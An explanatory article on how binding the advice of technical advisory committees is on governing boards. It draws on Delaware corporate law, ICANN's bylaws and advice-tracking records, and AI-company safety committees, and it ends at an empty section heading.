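# Binding authority of technical advisory committees over governing boards

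## Boards, their advisers and the degrees of binding force

A governing board is the group of people with final legal responsibility for an organisation's decisions. Boards that oversee technical systems take much of their advice from committees of specialists, who usually understand those systems better than the directors do. The binding force of that advice is the extent to which it limits what the board may lawfully do. Some boards need only consider the committee's recommendations, while a few must follow them. Most arrangements fall somewhere in between, depending on details in the rules such as a deadline, a required share of the votes or a right to withhold consent.

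Managers run the organisation from day to day. The board chooses them, guides their strategy, monitors their performance and replaces them if necessary. It also decides what kinds of risk the organisation will accept, and how much. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, says in its principles of corporate governance that a board may set up a committee to help with risk but should keep final responsibility for overseeing it. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, which consists of a duty of loyalty to the company and a duty of care in making decisions. The duty of care requires directors to act on a fully informed basis, which leads them to seek advice. The OECD also wants the law to shield directors from lawsuits over decisions that turn out badly, provided they decided diligently, on good information and without a conflict of interest, so directors have reason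 to consult experts for their own protection as well as for the company's benefit.

Boards struggle to get good information because the managers who supply it are the people they should be watching. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out that many directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them, and so need an independent ally inside the company.

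### ICANN and the frontier AI company

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and numerical addresses. Its board has 16 voting directors. According to ICANN's guide, a nominating committee picks eight of them, three policy-making organisations pick two each, the body for individual internet users picks one, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat. The three policy-making organisations and their councils send policy to the board. The council for generic names (endings such as .com) includes registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial users, and manages the process that produces a recommendation. The advisory committees are separate from the councils, and ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) provide for at least four. The Security and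 Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) advises on the security of naming and addressing, and another committee covers the root servers, the machines at the top of the naming system. A third represents individual users. The fourth, the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), consists of governments and advises on public policy, so it is not a technical body. Later amendments, in the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026), concern a customers' committee and periodic reviews, not the advisory committees.

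A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, builds the most advanced AI systems and has a board with the usual functions. Management runs the research and the business and prepares each new model for release. Safety staff look for dangerous abilities and ways to misuse the model, and they work for the same managers whose schedule their findings may delay. Outside evaluators include audit firms, academic groups and "red teams", who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Schuett and colleagues regard deployment as a decisive moment because the company can still find a fault and stop the release. They describe a trade-off between inside and outside advisers. Insiders know how the company works and get information more easily, but senior managers can disband their group, and insiders have less protection if they press an unwelcome point. Outsiders are more independent but see mostly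 what the company chooses to show them. This account dates from 2023, but the trade-off does not depend on how any one company is organised.

### Who counts as an adviser

An advisory committee gives the board findings or recommendations and has no legal power to act for the organisation. A board committee consists of directors to whom the full board has delegated some of its powers, and its decisions within those powers are the organisation's decisions. An outsider cannot always tell from a committee's members or title which kind it is. ICANN's bylaws allow an advisory committee to consist entirely of directors, but that committee still cannot act for the organisation. They also allow the board to delegate all of its legal authority to a board committee except for a short list of matters, including the budget, changes to the bylaws and the filling of vacancies. OpenAI's Safety and Security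 Committee is a board committee, although its name suggests a panel of advisers.

Regulators differ from both because their power comes from public law, so they can use it without the agreement of anyone inside the organisation. The audit regulators that the OECD recommends, for example, inspect audit firms, investigate them and impose sanctions. Auditors have a narrower task than advisers, which is to give an opinion on whether something conforms to a standard. A financial auditor reports whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, and management remains responsible for the accounts. An auditor of an AI company might likewise find that staff skipped a test required by company policy, while advisers would address whether to hold back the product.

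By law, committees that advise the United States government ordinarily cannot bind it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, their function should be "advisory only", and the official or agency concerned should decide the matter. *5 U.S.C. § 1008* allows exceptions only where a statute or presidential directive specifically provides for them. Private organisations have more freedom to choose, but there too advice is generally not binding unless a written rule makes it so.

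### Degrees of binding force

Suppose a company plans to release software on 1 June. Early in May, its advisory committee finds a fault and sends the board a single recommendation: "postpone this release until the fault is fixed". The board has 15 directors, and most want to go ahead.

The weakest rule requires board members only to *consider* the advice. They must have the recommendation and weigh it honestly before they decide. They may then release on 1 June by an ordinary vote, without telling the committee why. A breach is hard to prove, because a line in the minutes recording a discussion is usually accepted as evidence that one took place.

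A *duty to respond* also requires the board to answer the committee and give reasons. The board can still release the software on 1 June, but somebody must now write down why the fault is tolerable, and that explanation will be embarrassing if the fault later does harm. The rule is weak because the reasons need not come before the release, so the directors could release the software in June and send their reasons in September.

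The next degree is therefore a duty to *answer by a date*. If the board must reply by 25 May, the committee learns the outcome while the release can still be postponed. A 90-day limit would have been too long to help with this release. A deadline also needs a *silence rule*, which sets what happens if the board doesn't answer in time. The advice might lapse, take effect as though the board had accepted it, or pass to another body for decision. Without a silence rule, the software still goes out when the board misses the deadline, even though the board has broken its own procedure.

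A bare majority of directors can prevail under all of these rules, but not where the board may *refuse only by a supermajority*, a required share of the votes above one half. Refusing then requires an override, a board decision to depart from advice that would otherwise stand. With all 15 directors voting, an ordinary majority is eight and two thirds is ten, so six directors who side with the committee can hold up the release against nine who do not. A 60 percent threshold would require nine votes, one more than an ordinary majority. On a board of ten it would make no difference, since six votes are both a majority and 60 percent. The rule also has to specify whether the share is of all directors or only of those present. Schuett and colleagues mention a different design, in which directors may override their advisers if they reach the same voting majority as the advisers did, so overriding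 unanimous advice would require a unanimous board.

An *approval right* goes further, because the board cannot release the software without the committee's consent, even if all fifteen directors agree. They would have to repair the fault to the committee's satisfaction, persuade the committee to change its mind, or drop the release. The committee cannot force the board to release anything or choose how the fault is repaired.

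Finally, the board may have *no override at all*. It must follow any recommendation the committee makes within its remit, and it cannot lawfully depart from one by holding a vote or giving good reasons. The directors may postpone for longer than the committee asked, but not for a shorter time.

In this example, an approval right and a rule of no override produce the same delay. Their effects differ if the committee never examines the software. A board that needs the committee's consent cannot release the software, whereas a board that merely lacks an override has no recommendation to follow and can proceed. An overworked committee with an approval right may therefore block things it has no objection to. However, a rule of no override can cover advice that an approval right cannot, such as a recommendation to withdraw a product already on sale. The order of the degrees is a fair guide to how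 much freedom the board loses, but only a rough guide among the strongest degrees.

A committee with an approval right, or whose recommendations nobody can override, is no longer advisory in the ordinary sense, and company law limits how much of that power a board may give away. Even a board that cannot lawfully override a committee may still do so in practice. Schuett and colleagues note that if a company agrees by contract to obey an outside panel and then disobeys, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Advisers with no formal power can still have considerable influence, because they can publish their advice or resign in protest, and staff can threaten to leave. The prospect of such actions may deter a board from ignoring advice it is legally free to reject.

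### Who decides, how soon, and who hears of it

Arguments about advice tend to confuse who decides, how soon they must decide, and who is told. Only the supermajority, the approval right and the absence of an override change who decides or how many of them must agree. A duty to respond leaves the decision with the board, and so does a deadline, unless the advice takes effect if the board does not respond in time.

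RAPID, a scheme published in *Harvard Business Review*, divides decision-making into five roles: recommend, agree, perform, give input and decide. The distinction between recommending and agreeing is useful for advisory committees. A committee that recommends a postponement has finished its work once it delivers the recommendation, while a committee that must agree can stop the release by refusing. None of the roles covers the timetable or the audience, so a company could assign all five and still leave its advisers waiting months for an answer.

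A board can be strictly required to publish its decisions without giving up any of its power to make them. ICANN must post its board's resolutions by the end of the second business day after a meeting, except on certain matters such as personnel and legal questions, but the public has no vote on them. Conversely, a company could give its safety committee the right to approve releases but keep every use of that right secret. If the committee postponed a release because of a fault, customers running an older version with the same fault would not find out.

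Advisers also need information from the board. If a committee first hears of the software on 2 June, it is too late to postpone anything, whatever the committee's rights. ICANN partly addresses this by seating liaisons from the SSAC, the GAC and the root-server committee at board meetings, where they can read the papers and join the discussion but not vote.

### Power over the people who decide

Some bodies have no say over individual releases but have considerable power over who the directors are. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. ICANN's Empowered Community, made up of the organization's constituent groups, can remove any director it has designated and does not have to give a reason.

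In the June example, a body that could only replace directors would struggle to postpone the release, because the software might be in use before new directors were found and seated. Nor could the body simply instruct the directors it had chosen. ICANN's directors must act as individuals in what they reasonably believe to be ICANN's best interests, not as representatives of whoever nominated them, and the OECD takes a similar position on company directors. However, the power to appoint and remove directors extends to every decision the board makes, including those on which no adviser has commented, and directors may follow the wishes of whoever can dismiss them without needing instructions.

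Boards can also hold this power over their advisers. ICANN's board appoints the chair and members of the SSAC and can remove members after consulting the committee, while governments choose their own representatives on the GAC. Even if a committee in the SSAC's position had a formal right of approval, it might hesitate to use it against directors who decide whether to reappoint its members.

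## What a board can legally hand over

A board can legally follow every recommendation its advisers make, but it generally cannot promise in advance to do so. Directors have a fiduciary duty to answer for their decisions, and such a promise would oblige them to adopt a recommendation even if they had come to think it would harm the organisation. Courts have refused to enforce many such promises. The exceptions depend on where the organisation is legally based and which document contains the promise.

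### Delaware and the directors' own judgement

Many large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's charter (the certificate of incorporation it files with the state) provides otherwise. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide, calls this the law's central mandate and links it to the directors' duties of loyalty and care.

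In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, Laster (2024) reviewed the cases on boards that had given decisions away. The case most like an advisory committee is *Field*, where a board agreed to swap new shares for another party's shares and let an appraiser set the exchange ratio within a floor and a ceiling. The court struck the arrangement down because the directors had committed the company before they saw the appraisal. A promise to follow a safety committee has the same defect, because the directors are agreeing to adopt a recommendation that hasn't been written yet. This is true even if the committee knows far more than the directors and the promise covers only a narrow subject.

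An outsider's expertise on a question does not give the board more power to hand over the decision. In *ACE*, a company had agreed not to talk to rival bidders unless its lawyers advised that the directors' fiduciary duties required it. The judge thought the clause was probably invalid, since directors must decide for themselves what their duties demand. A board also cannot freely bind its successors. In *Quickturn*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a takeover defence that newly elected directors could not have withdrawn for six months, even though it did not limit them in any other way.

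Every contract limits a board. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Grimes*, observing that a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. Laster therefore distinguished commercial contracts from arrangements about who governs the company. A commercial contract exchanges something, usually ends at some point, and normally leaves a company free to break it and pay damages. Governance arrangements are about control. They tend to run indefinitely, and courts usually enforce them by ordering compliance. On that test, a company that pays a laboratory to examine one product and agrees not to ship without a certificate has probably made a commercial contract. An open-ended promise to obey a safety panel looks much more like a governance arrangement.

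Rules about procedure are safer. In *AFSCME*, the Supreme Court held that bylaws may regulate how directors reach a decision but may not dictate the decision itself, and section 141(b) expressly lets bylaws require more than a majority vote of the board. Bylaws can therefore generally require the board to respond to advice, meet a deadline or reach a supermajority. Giving the committee a right of approval, or barring the board from overriding it, needs a stronger legal basis. A rule that turns unanswered advice into a decision is harder to classify, because it may bind the company without any director having voted.

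In an earlier decision, *Sample v. Morgan*, the court favoured a looser approach, under which judges would ask whether directors breached their duties in signing a contract rather than strike down whole kinds of promise. Laster considered that view isolated. The legislature soon moved towards it, but only for contracts with stockholders.

### Committees of directors and reliance on experts

Under section 141(c) of the Delaware Code, a board can delegate nearly all its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The committee may not change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote, such as most mergers. Companies formed before July 1996 have a somewhat different list of exceptions unless they opt into the newer rule. To cast a binding vote on such a committee, a specialist must therefore join the board and accept a director's duties. Section 141(d) lets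 a charter give one director more votes than the others, so a company could in principle elect a security expert and give that person extra votes on releases.

Advisers who stay outside the board benefit from section 141(e) because it fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's opinion, provided the expert was chosen with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Directors who reject an expert's opinion get no matching protection from the section and must depend on the general deference that courts show to careful and loyal business decisions. Cautious directors therefore have a reason to follow advice, but the law leaves them free to refuse it.

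### Contracts with stockholders after *Moelis*

The *Moelis* case, which led to the present rule on consent rights, concerned a founder's power rather than an expert's. Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in April 2014. The day before trading began, the company agreed that its board would get his written consent before acting in any of eighteen categories, which together covered nearly everything a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. The following February, Laster struck down most of the disputed terms and rejected the argument that Moelis held only vetoes. Directors who need someone else's permission to act can only propose options, as managers do to a board.

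The legislature responded within months. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers* allows a company, despite section 141(a), to contract with current or prospective stockholders and to require the consent of "persons or bodies" before it takes specified actions. The contract may not contradict the charter or include anything a charter could not lawfully contain. According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2024), a Delaware law firm, the change also applies to agreements made before it took effect on 1 August 2024, but not to lawsuits already pending. The latest revision leaves sections 122(18) and 141 in force and unchanged, since *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Richards, Layton & Finger, 2026) lists changes only to sections 242, 275 and 312.

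The pension fund's case continued under the old law, and in January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the court held the terms voidable rather than void, because the company could lawfully have put them in its charter. The fund had waited nine years to sue, which was too long for a challenge to voidable terms. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid. A defective promise to obey advisers might likewise survive if nobody challenges it in time.

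Section 122(18) is awkward for an advisory committee because the contract has to be with a stockholder. A stockholder could insist on a clause requiring the committee's consent, and the wording about persons and bodies seems broad enough to allow it. But the stockholder and the company could later agree to drop the clause. Giving the committee one share might not solve the problem, since the statute covers stockholders only when they contract "in their capacity as such". In April 2026, a Delaware judge held in *Masimo v. Kiani* that a chief executive's employment agreement met this requirement, partly because it gave the executive, who also owned shares, unusual influence over the board's composition. The judge left the full scope of the phrase open.

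### Five routes, and who can close them

A *charter provision* is the most direct route. Section 141(a) lets the charter assign board powers to whatever "person or persons" it names, so the charter could make each release depend on a committee's consent. Stockholders can ask a court to enforce the charter, but a committee that owns no shares ordinarily cannot, so its power depends on investors who may prefer the release. The board and the stockholders can together remove the clause by amending the charter, though the charter can set a higher bar for amendment. OpenAI has combined a charter clause with a contract.

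Managers must carry out a *board committee*'s decisions as they would the full board's, so enforcement is usually simple. But unless the charter or bylaws prevent it, the full board can normally dissolve the committee, narrow its powers or replace its members, even a week before an unwelcome decision.

A *contract with an outside body* gives that body its own right to sue, if it is a legal person. Schuett and colleagues suggest setting up an external ethics board as a separate nonprofit or company, with a contract between it and the AI company. Meta has a similar contract for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts. The parties can agree to cancel such a contract, or one of them can use an exit clause. If the outside body owns no stock, the older objections under section 141(a) still apply to a Delaware company that gives away a core decision. The body may also struggle to show financial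 loss from a breach, so damages would be a weak remedy.

Special shares avoid some of these difficulties. Laster noted that a board could issue a single "golden share" with special voting rights if its charter allows it. The share's terms become part of the charter and so satisfy section 141(a). The holder can sue as a stockholder and ordinarily must approve any change that damages the special rights. A class of shares can also carry the right to elect certain directors, and only that class can then vote to remove them without cause. Anthropic's trust gets its power over the board from such a class. The protection depends heavily on the drafting, because the terms can include an expiry date or another means of ending it.

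A *statute* is the hardest route for a company to reverse because only lawmakers can repeal it. The statute determines whether a regulator, a private party or anyone else can enforce it. It can also reward obedience to a committee without requiring it. Section 144 of the Delaware Code, for example, protects directors from certain lawsuits over a deal with a controlling stockholder if a committee of disinterested directors had the power to reject the deal and approved it. A legislature could offer similar protection to boards that submit a dangerous product to qualified reviewers.

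### California law and ICANN's committees

ICANN is a California nonprofit public-benefit corporation, so it has no shares to issue. Section 5210 of California's Corporations Code lets a board delegate management to any person, a management company or a committee of any composition, as long as all corporate powers stay under the board's ultimate direction. The main exception is for decisions reserved to the corporation's members, meaning those with a legal right to vote on matters such as electing directors or dissolving the corporation. ICANN has never given its participants that status. California law also protects directors who rely on experts, but they must inquire further when the circumstances call for it.

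ICANN's bylaws give the organisation's powers to its board, except where the bylaws or articles of incorporation provide otherwise. Section 12.1 denies advisory committees those powers, but sections 14.1 and 14.2 let the board delegate most of them to committees of directors.

### The Empowered Community

In March 2014 the United States government said it intended to give up its oversight of the internet's central naming and numbering functions, which ICANN performed under a government contract. The possibility of losing that contract had been an outside check on ICANN's board. A working group from across ICANN's constituent groups set out to replace that check by giving the community the power to reject budgets, strategic plans and bylaw changes, and to dismiss directors.

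The simplest solution would have been a bylaw requiring the board to obey the community. But the constituent groups had no clear legal personality, so it was uncertain whether they could sue to enforce it. Even if they could, the board might argue that its fiduciary duty obliged it to keep the final say over money and strategy.

In August 2015 the working group proposed making the community ICANN's sole legal member. California law would then have supported the community's reserved powers and given it standing in court. ICANN's board objected because legal members also acquire rights that the reform did not need, including rights to sue on the corporation's behalf and to dissolve it. Directors were wary of giving such powers to a new and untested body, and offered binding arbitration over breaches of the bylaws instead. Arbitration would have helped if the board broke a rule, but would have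 done much less about a lawful but unpopular budget.

The two sides settled that autumn on a more limited legal status. California lets a nonprofit's bylaws name a *designator*, a person or body that appoints directors and can remove them without cause. The Empowered Community has been ICANN's designator since 1 October 2016. It is a nonprofit association with five participants: the three policy-making organisations, the committee for individual internet users and the GAC. In practice, the groups that used to choose directors still choose them, and the Empowered Community formally appoints their choices.

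The Empowered Community can also reject budgets, strategic and operating plans, and ordinary bylaw changes. The board needs its approval to change the articles or the Fundamental Bylaws, which include the main provisions protecting the community's powers. California law firmly supports this requirement because it allows bylaws to require an outsider's consent to amend them. The power over budgets is more vulnerable to the fiduciary objection, so the threat of dismissal matters more there. If the board defied a rejection, the community could seek independent review, go to court or, with the support of four of its five participants, remove the whole board. The bylaws provide for a caretaker budget so that ICANN can keep operating during a budget dispute.

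The GAC both advises ICANN's board and belongs to the body that can challenge the board, so governments might have persuaded the board to adopt their advice and then helped to defeat a challenge to it. ICANN's bylaws therefore take away the GAC's vote when the community challenges a decision in which the GAC's consensus advice was a material factor. Decisions that normally need four supporters then need three, since otherwise all four remaining participants would have to agree. When the community wants to recall the whole board, the GAC loses its vote only if an independent panel has found that the board broke the articles or bylaws in carrying out the advice. The same reform required a 60 percent vote of the board to reject the GAC's consensus advice.

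Neither the SSAC nor the root-server committee is a participant in the Empowered Community. If the board approved a new domain ending that the SSAC considered unsafe, the SSAC would have no vote to stop it. The five participants could reject the approval only if it formed part of a budget, a plan or another decision on the community's list. They could remove directors over it, but that would be a drastic response to one disputed technical judgement, and the new directors would still have to decide whether to reverse the approval.

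## The duty to answer and its deadlines at ICANN

ICANN's two technical committees, the SSAC and the Root Server System Advisory Committee (RSSAC), have no vote on the board or in the Empowered Community. Their main legal right against the directors is the right to an answer, which comes from a single sentence in the bylaws.

### What the board owes its committees

Under section 12.3 of ICANN's bylaws, an advisory committee must put its advice in a clear written statement and give its reasons. The board must then respond "in a timely manner", explaining what action it took and why. The bylaw sets no number of days. It also sets no consequence if the board never responds, so unanswered advice doesn't take effect, lapse or pass to anyone else.

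A committee that has waited a year can complain that the board is late, but it would have to argue over what "timely" means for that piece of advice. The wording also allows the board to act first and explain afterwards. Governments have a stronger position, because the board needs a 60 percent vote to reject their consensus advice.

The board can also appoint panels of outside experts under section 13.1. A panel on technical questions works to terms of reference that include a schedule, but the section does not oblige the board to reply to the panel. The panel's advice is "advisory and not binding" under section 13.1(e). Article 12 has no equivalent sentence about the SSAC and the RSSAC, although their advice does not bind the board either. The standing committees may comment on a panel's advice before the board decides, so the SSAC could object if the board sought a second opinion.

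### How the sentence entered the bylaws

The duty to respond dates from the second Accountability and Transparency Review, a periodic examination of how well ICANN explains its decisions and takes in outside views. In September 2013 the review team considered a draft under which the committees' advice "shall be duly taken into account", the phrase that the bylaws use for government advice. *Final Language* (Jansen, 2013), circulated a day later, contained the agreed wording, which dropped that phrase but kept the duty to respond and explain. This duty became the team's recommendation 9.1. According to ICANN, the recommendation called for a bylaw amendment to make a response mandatory.

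The duty to answer took three years to adopt. The committee for individual internet users pressed for recommendation 9.1 in a declaration that the board acknowledged in September 2014. ICANN's notes of a later discussion among the users' representatives include a complaint that they had heard nothing since the board approved the review's recommendations at least a year earlier. One representative suggested raising the matter with the working group on ICANN's accountability, which was dealing with bylaw changes. According to ICANNWiki, a reference site about the organisation, the duty appears in the bylaws as amended on 1 October 2016 and has not changed since.

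ICANN had meanwhile logged the users' demand for timely answers as a separate piece of advice. The status page for ICANN's *The 2nd At-Large Summit (ATLAS II)* links to the board's letter about its completion, dated 19 October 2016, more than two years after the users made the request.

### The Action Request Register

ICANN's staff manage advice through a database called the Action Request Register, in five phases, none of which has a time limit. Staff first enter the document and confirm receipt. In the second phase, as ICANN's *ALAC Advice* explains, they draft an "Understanding of Request" and send it to the committee, so that both sides agree on the requested actions before anyone evaluates them. In the third, staff assess those actions and prepare papers for the board. Advice that ICANN decides to carry out moves to the fourth phase, implementation, and the fifth is for confirming that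 the item can close. Staff can also defer an item in the third or fourth phase while they wait for outside work to finish.

On 16 August 2024, for example, the SSAC issued advice on automating part of DNSSEC, the system of digital signatures that lets computers check domain-name data. The board accepted the advice on 14 September 2025, according to ICANN's *Board Technical Committee (BTC) Activity Report* (2025), and told staff to implement two of the recommendations. ICANN closed the item on 3 September 2026. The SSAC waited 13 months for a decision and nearly 12 more for the work to finish.

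Some delays have a technical cause. In January 2021 the Root Zone Evolution Review Committee, a separate group that includes representatives of many organisations involved in the root server system, recommended a study of the costs, benefits and risks of signing certain data about the root servers. The board accepted the recommendation three years later, on 21 January 2024. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) explains that the recommendation depended on an earlier study, requested by the RSSAC, which reached the board only in September 2023. The new study was expected to cost less than $50,000. It made sense to wait for the first study before ordering the second, but a board in that position can still tell the committee early on what it is waiting for.

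### Why "closed" need not mean "carried out"

ICANN considers an item closed when it has processed the advice "as much as is relevant" and no work remains on it as board advice. This includes recommendations that have been implemented and documents that the committee confirms asked nothing of the board. An item can also close while work continues, if staff have moved that work into ICANN's ordinary operations or another project. The definition is loose enough to cover a recommendation the board has rejected, since a rejection also leaves no work to do.

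The closing date alone is therefore weak evidence of what happened to the advice. On 17 December 2024 ICANN closed five SSAC documents issued between 2010 and 2017, on subjects as different as emoji in domain names and the growth of the root zone. It is more likely that ICANN was clearing out old entries than that five separate projects finished on the same day. The RSSAC's list has a similar cluster, with about twenty documents closed on 18 May 2017.

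### The size of the backlog

The register held 143 open items on 31 July 2021, according to ICANN's *Recommendations to the Board* (2021). Of these, 51 came from the SSAC, 15 from the RSSAC, 50 from the users' committee and 27 from the GAC. ICANN had closed 23 items in the previous twelve months, including 12 from the SSAC. At that rate, clearing the register would have taken about six years, even with no new advice.

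The SSAC's share had grown only slightly since July 2018, when it had 46 open items. That earlier count comes from *Independent Review of the ICANN Security and Stability Advisory Committee* (Hershkop, Llop and colleagues, 2018), an outside assessment that ICANN commissioned under its bylaws.

| Phase | SSAC, July 2018 | SSAC, July 2021 | All four committees, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and acknowledge | 0 | 2 | 43 |
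| Understand | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Evaluate and consider | 0 | 3 | 35 |
| Implement | 27 | 20 | 32 |
| Close | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Total open | 46 | 51 | 143 |

An open item may already have been answered. In 2021, only 14 of the SSAC's 51 open items were in the first three phases, where advice waits for a decision. The other 37 were in implementation or awaiting formal closure, and the duty to respond does little for advice that ICANN has already agreed to act on. The total for all committees is also misleading because 40 of the 43 items in the first phase came from the users' committee.

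These figures are out of date. ICANN (2023) said it moved its tracking to new wiki pages in July 2023 because the growing volume of advice had made the status of each piece hard to follow. More recent totals cover only the GAC. ICANN's *Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) Advice Status* (2024) lists 38 open items on 11 March 2024 and four items of consensus advice closed in the previous year. On 29 May 2026, Weinstein (2026) told the GAC's chair in *Status of GAC Advice in the Action Request Register (ARR)* that ICANN considered 20 open items implemented and ready for closure. The closest figure for the SSAC is ten documents closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. This can't be compared with the 12 items closed in 2020–21 because one document can contain several items.

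### From 17 days to 14 years

ICANN's *Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) Advice* shows that the time taken to close an item varies widely. On 10 April 2026 the SSAC issued comments on a plan to change the algorithm behind the root key, whose signatures protect the top of the naming system. ICANN closed the item 17 days later, on 27 April. The SSAC's comments of 15 July 2021 on a draft policy about domain registration data stayed open for nearly five years, until 28 May 2026. In December 2024 ICANN closed five documents together, and the one open longest, a report on the growth of the root zone, had been open for 14 years.

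The RSSAC's experience is similar. ICANN's *Root Server System Advisory Committee (RSSAC) Advice* shows that a statement on the same root-key plan closed within a week in April 2026, while the committee's technical analysis of how root servers are named, from August 2017, closed in May 2025. That analysis led to the study that delayed the Root Zone Evolution Review Committee's recommendation. Several RSSAC documents closed on the day they came out, but most of these were editions of the committee's operating procedures or its guidance on measurement, and probably needed nothing from the board.

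Seven SSAC documents issued since the start of 2025 closed within 20 days, one of them overnight, but this is weak evidence that ICANN has become much faster. Five of the seven were comments on other people's proposals, which tend to require less from the board than a report with its own recommendations. Any document from 2025 that takes three years to close is also missing from the count, because it is still open. A document presumably stays open until its last item closes, so the SSAC may have received answers on most of a long-running report years before the closing date.

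### What the 2018 review found

Hershkop and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people across ICANN, and many SSAC members told them that the board was slow to implement advice. An internal analysis by members of the SSAC's review working party found that some advice took more than two years to get from publication to a board resolution, and implementation could then take over a year more. Those members had a stake in the complaint, but none of the 19 people who answered a survey question on the board's timeliness called it very timely.

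Although the board was slow to answer, most respondents from the board and the SSAC thought that the board implemented the committee's advice often or more than often, and only one chose "not often". Board members said they relied on the advice, and blamed the delays on unclear recommendations, other business and the way advice reached them. They also wanted the SSAC to time its advice better. When asked where the committee most needed to improve, respondents from across ICANN chose faster advice more often than any other answer.

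The register made delays hard to measure. In 2018 it recorded the date of each piece of advice but no later dates, so a reader couldn't tell when staff had last updated an entry. The reviewers suggested adding that date and naming whoever was responsible for implementation. They also wanted the SSAC to number its recommendations and to discuss likely response times with its board liaison. None of their thirty recommendations would have set a deadline for the board, such as the one Meta accepts for answering its Oversight Board.

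### Six months for specific reviews

ICANN's board does have a fixed deadline for responding to "specific reviews" under section 4.6 of the bylaws. In these reviews, temporary teams examine subjects such as accountability or the security of the naming system. The board has six months after receiving a team's final report to decide whether to approve its recommendations. If it doesn't approve one, it must explain why in writing. The bylaws set no default outcome for a recommendation that the board leaves undecided.

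When the board first acted on the second security review team's report, in July 2021, it left a number of recommendations pending, at least partly because it wanted the team's representatives to clarify them. It decided on those recommendations about 16 months later, on 16 November 2022. A board can therefore meet the deadline for a whole report and still postpone the recommendations it finds difficult.

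The board's eventual answers were much fuller than section 12.3 would require. ICANN's *Scorecard SSR2 Pending Recommendations* (2022) gives a reason for each decision. For example, the board refused to build a disaster-recovery site outside North America because it could not justify the cost. It also rejected several proposals for new duties on the companies that sell and register domain names, because it had no power to impose those duties unilaterally.

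The team had recommended a business continuity plan based on a particular international standard. The board approved this "as complete", while noting that ICANN followed an American government guide and did not plan to introduce the international standards. The directors may well have been right that the existing plan was good enough, but a count of approvals would include this as accepted advice even though ICANN had declined to use the standard the team recommended.

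The six-month limit also applies only when there is a report. ICANN had been postponing new specific reviews by board resolution, and in 2026 it sought to put the pause into the bylaws while its community reconsidered the whole review system. The proposal in ICANN's *At-Large workspace* (2026) would pause reviews for 12 months, extendable to 24, and leave section 4.6 unchanged. Jeffrey (2026) informed the Empowered Community in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Standard Bylaws Amendment* that the board had approved the amendment on 3 May 2026. The deadline remains in force, but few reports are likely to trigger it for now.

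### Forty-five days, a forum and forty-five more

The strictest timetable applies to reviews of the IANA naming function, the job of maintaining the master list of top-level domains, which an ICANN affiliate performs under contract. A review team, which includes one member each from the SSAC and the RSSAC, can recommend changes to the contract. The changes take effect only if the councils for country-code and generic names each approve them by a supermajority and the board then approves them.

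The board has 45 days to accept or reject such a recommendation, counted from the councils' approval or the end of public comment, whichever is later. If it does nothing, the recommendation is "deemed rejected" under the bylaws, whereas section 12.3 sets no such default. Amendments in 2026 did not change this rule. The change to Article 18, reported in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (Jeffrey, 2026), concerns only how ICANN counts the five years between regular reviews.

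Suppose the second council approves a recommendation on 1 March, after public comment has closed. The board has until 15 April to decide. If it doesn't, ICANN's Secretary must notify the Empowered Community, whose administrators can then direct ICANN to hold a community forum on the rejection. The forum period ends 21 days after the notice, which is 6 May if the notice goes out at once. The board then has another 45 days, until 20 June, to uphold its rejection or approve the recommendation. The whole process takes 111 days, but it could take longer because the bylaws set no deadline for the Secretary's notice.

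At the forum that follows the board's silence, the recommendation's supporters can challenge the directors in public, but under the bylaws the board need not change its decision as a result. The board must then vote for or against the recommendation by 20 June and publish the outcome. If it missed that date as well, the recommendation would still not take effect, because only the board can approve it.

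An open refusal leads to the same forum, so directors who stay silent gain little more than a few weeks' delay and not having to defend a vote immediately. The recommendation's supporters gain more from the rule, because they know by a fixed date that they have to start arguing. If the same rule had covered the SSAC's comments of July 2021, any request in them that the board had left undecided would have counted as rejected by 29 August, and the committee could have contested the refusal that autumn.

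A 45-day limit would be too short for some technical advice. The Root Zone Evolution Review Committee's recommendation depended on a study that took until 2023, so under this rule the board would have had to accept it without the study's results or let it fail. Recommendations on the IANA contract are easier to decide quickly because, before the 45 days begin, the review team has consulted the board, the affiliate and the public, and two councils have voted. SSAC advice can reach the board without any of these steps.

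ICANN's bylaws also attach consequences to silence elsewhere. If the board hasn't complied with a valid decision of the Empowered Community within 30 days, the bylaws treat the board as having refused, and the community can begin mediation. Silence from the community, however, counts as acceptance. The board's ordinary bylaw amendments stand unless the community rejects them in time, and the bylaws treat the community as having accepted a mediated settlement unless it starts a formal challenge within 80 days.

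The amendment pausing specific reviews shows how much that presumption favours the board. On 1 June 2026, the users' committee filed a petition to reject the amendment. The petition needed support from at least one other participant in the Empowered Community by 9 June, and none gave it. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the challenge that day, without the other four participants having to vote on the pause.

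## Votes needed to reject advice at ICANN

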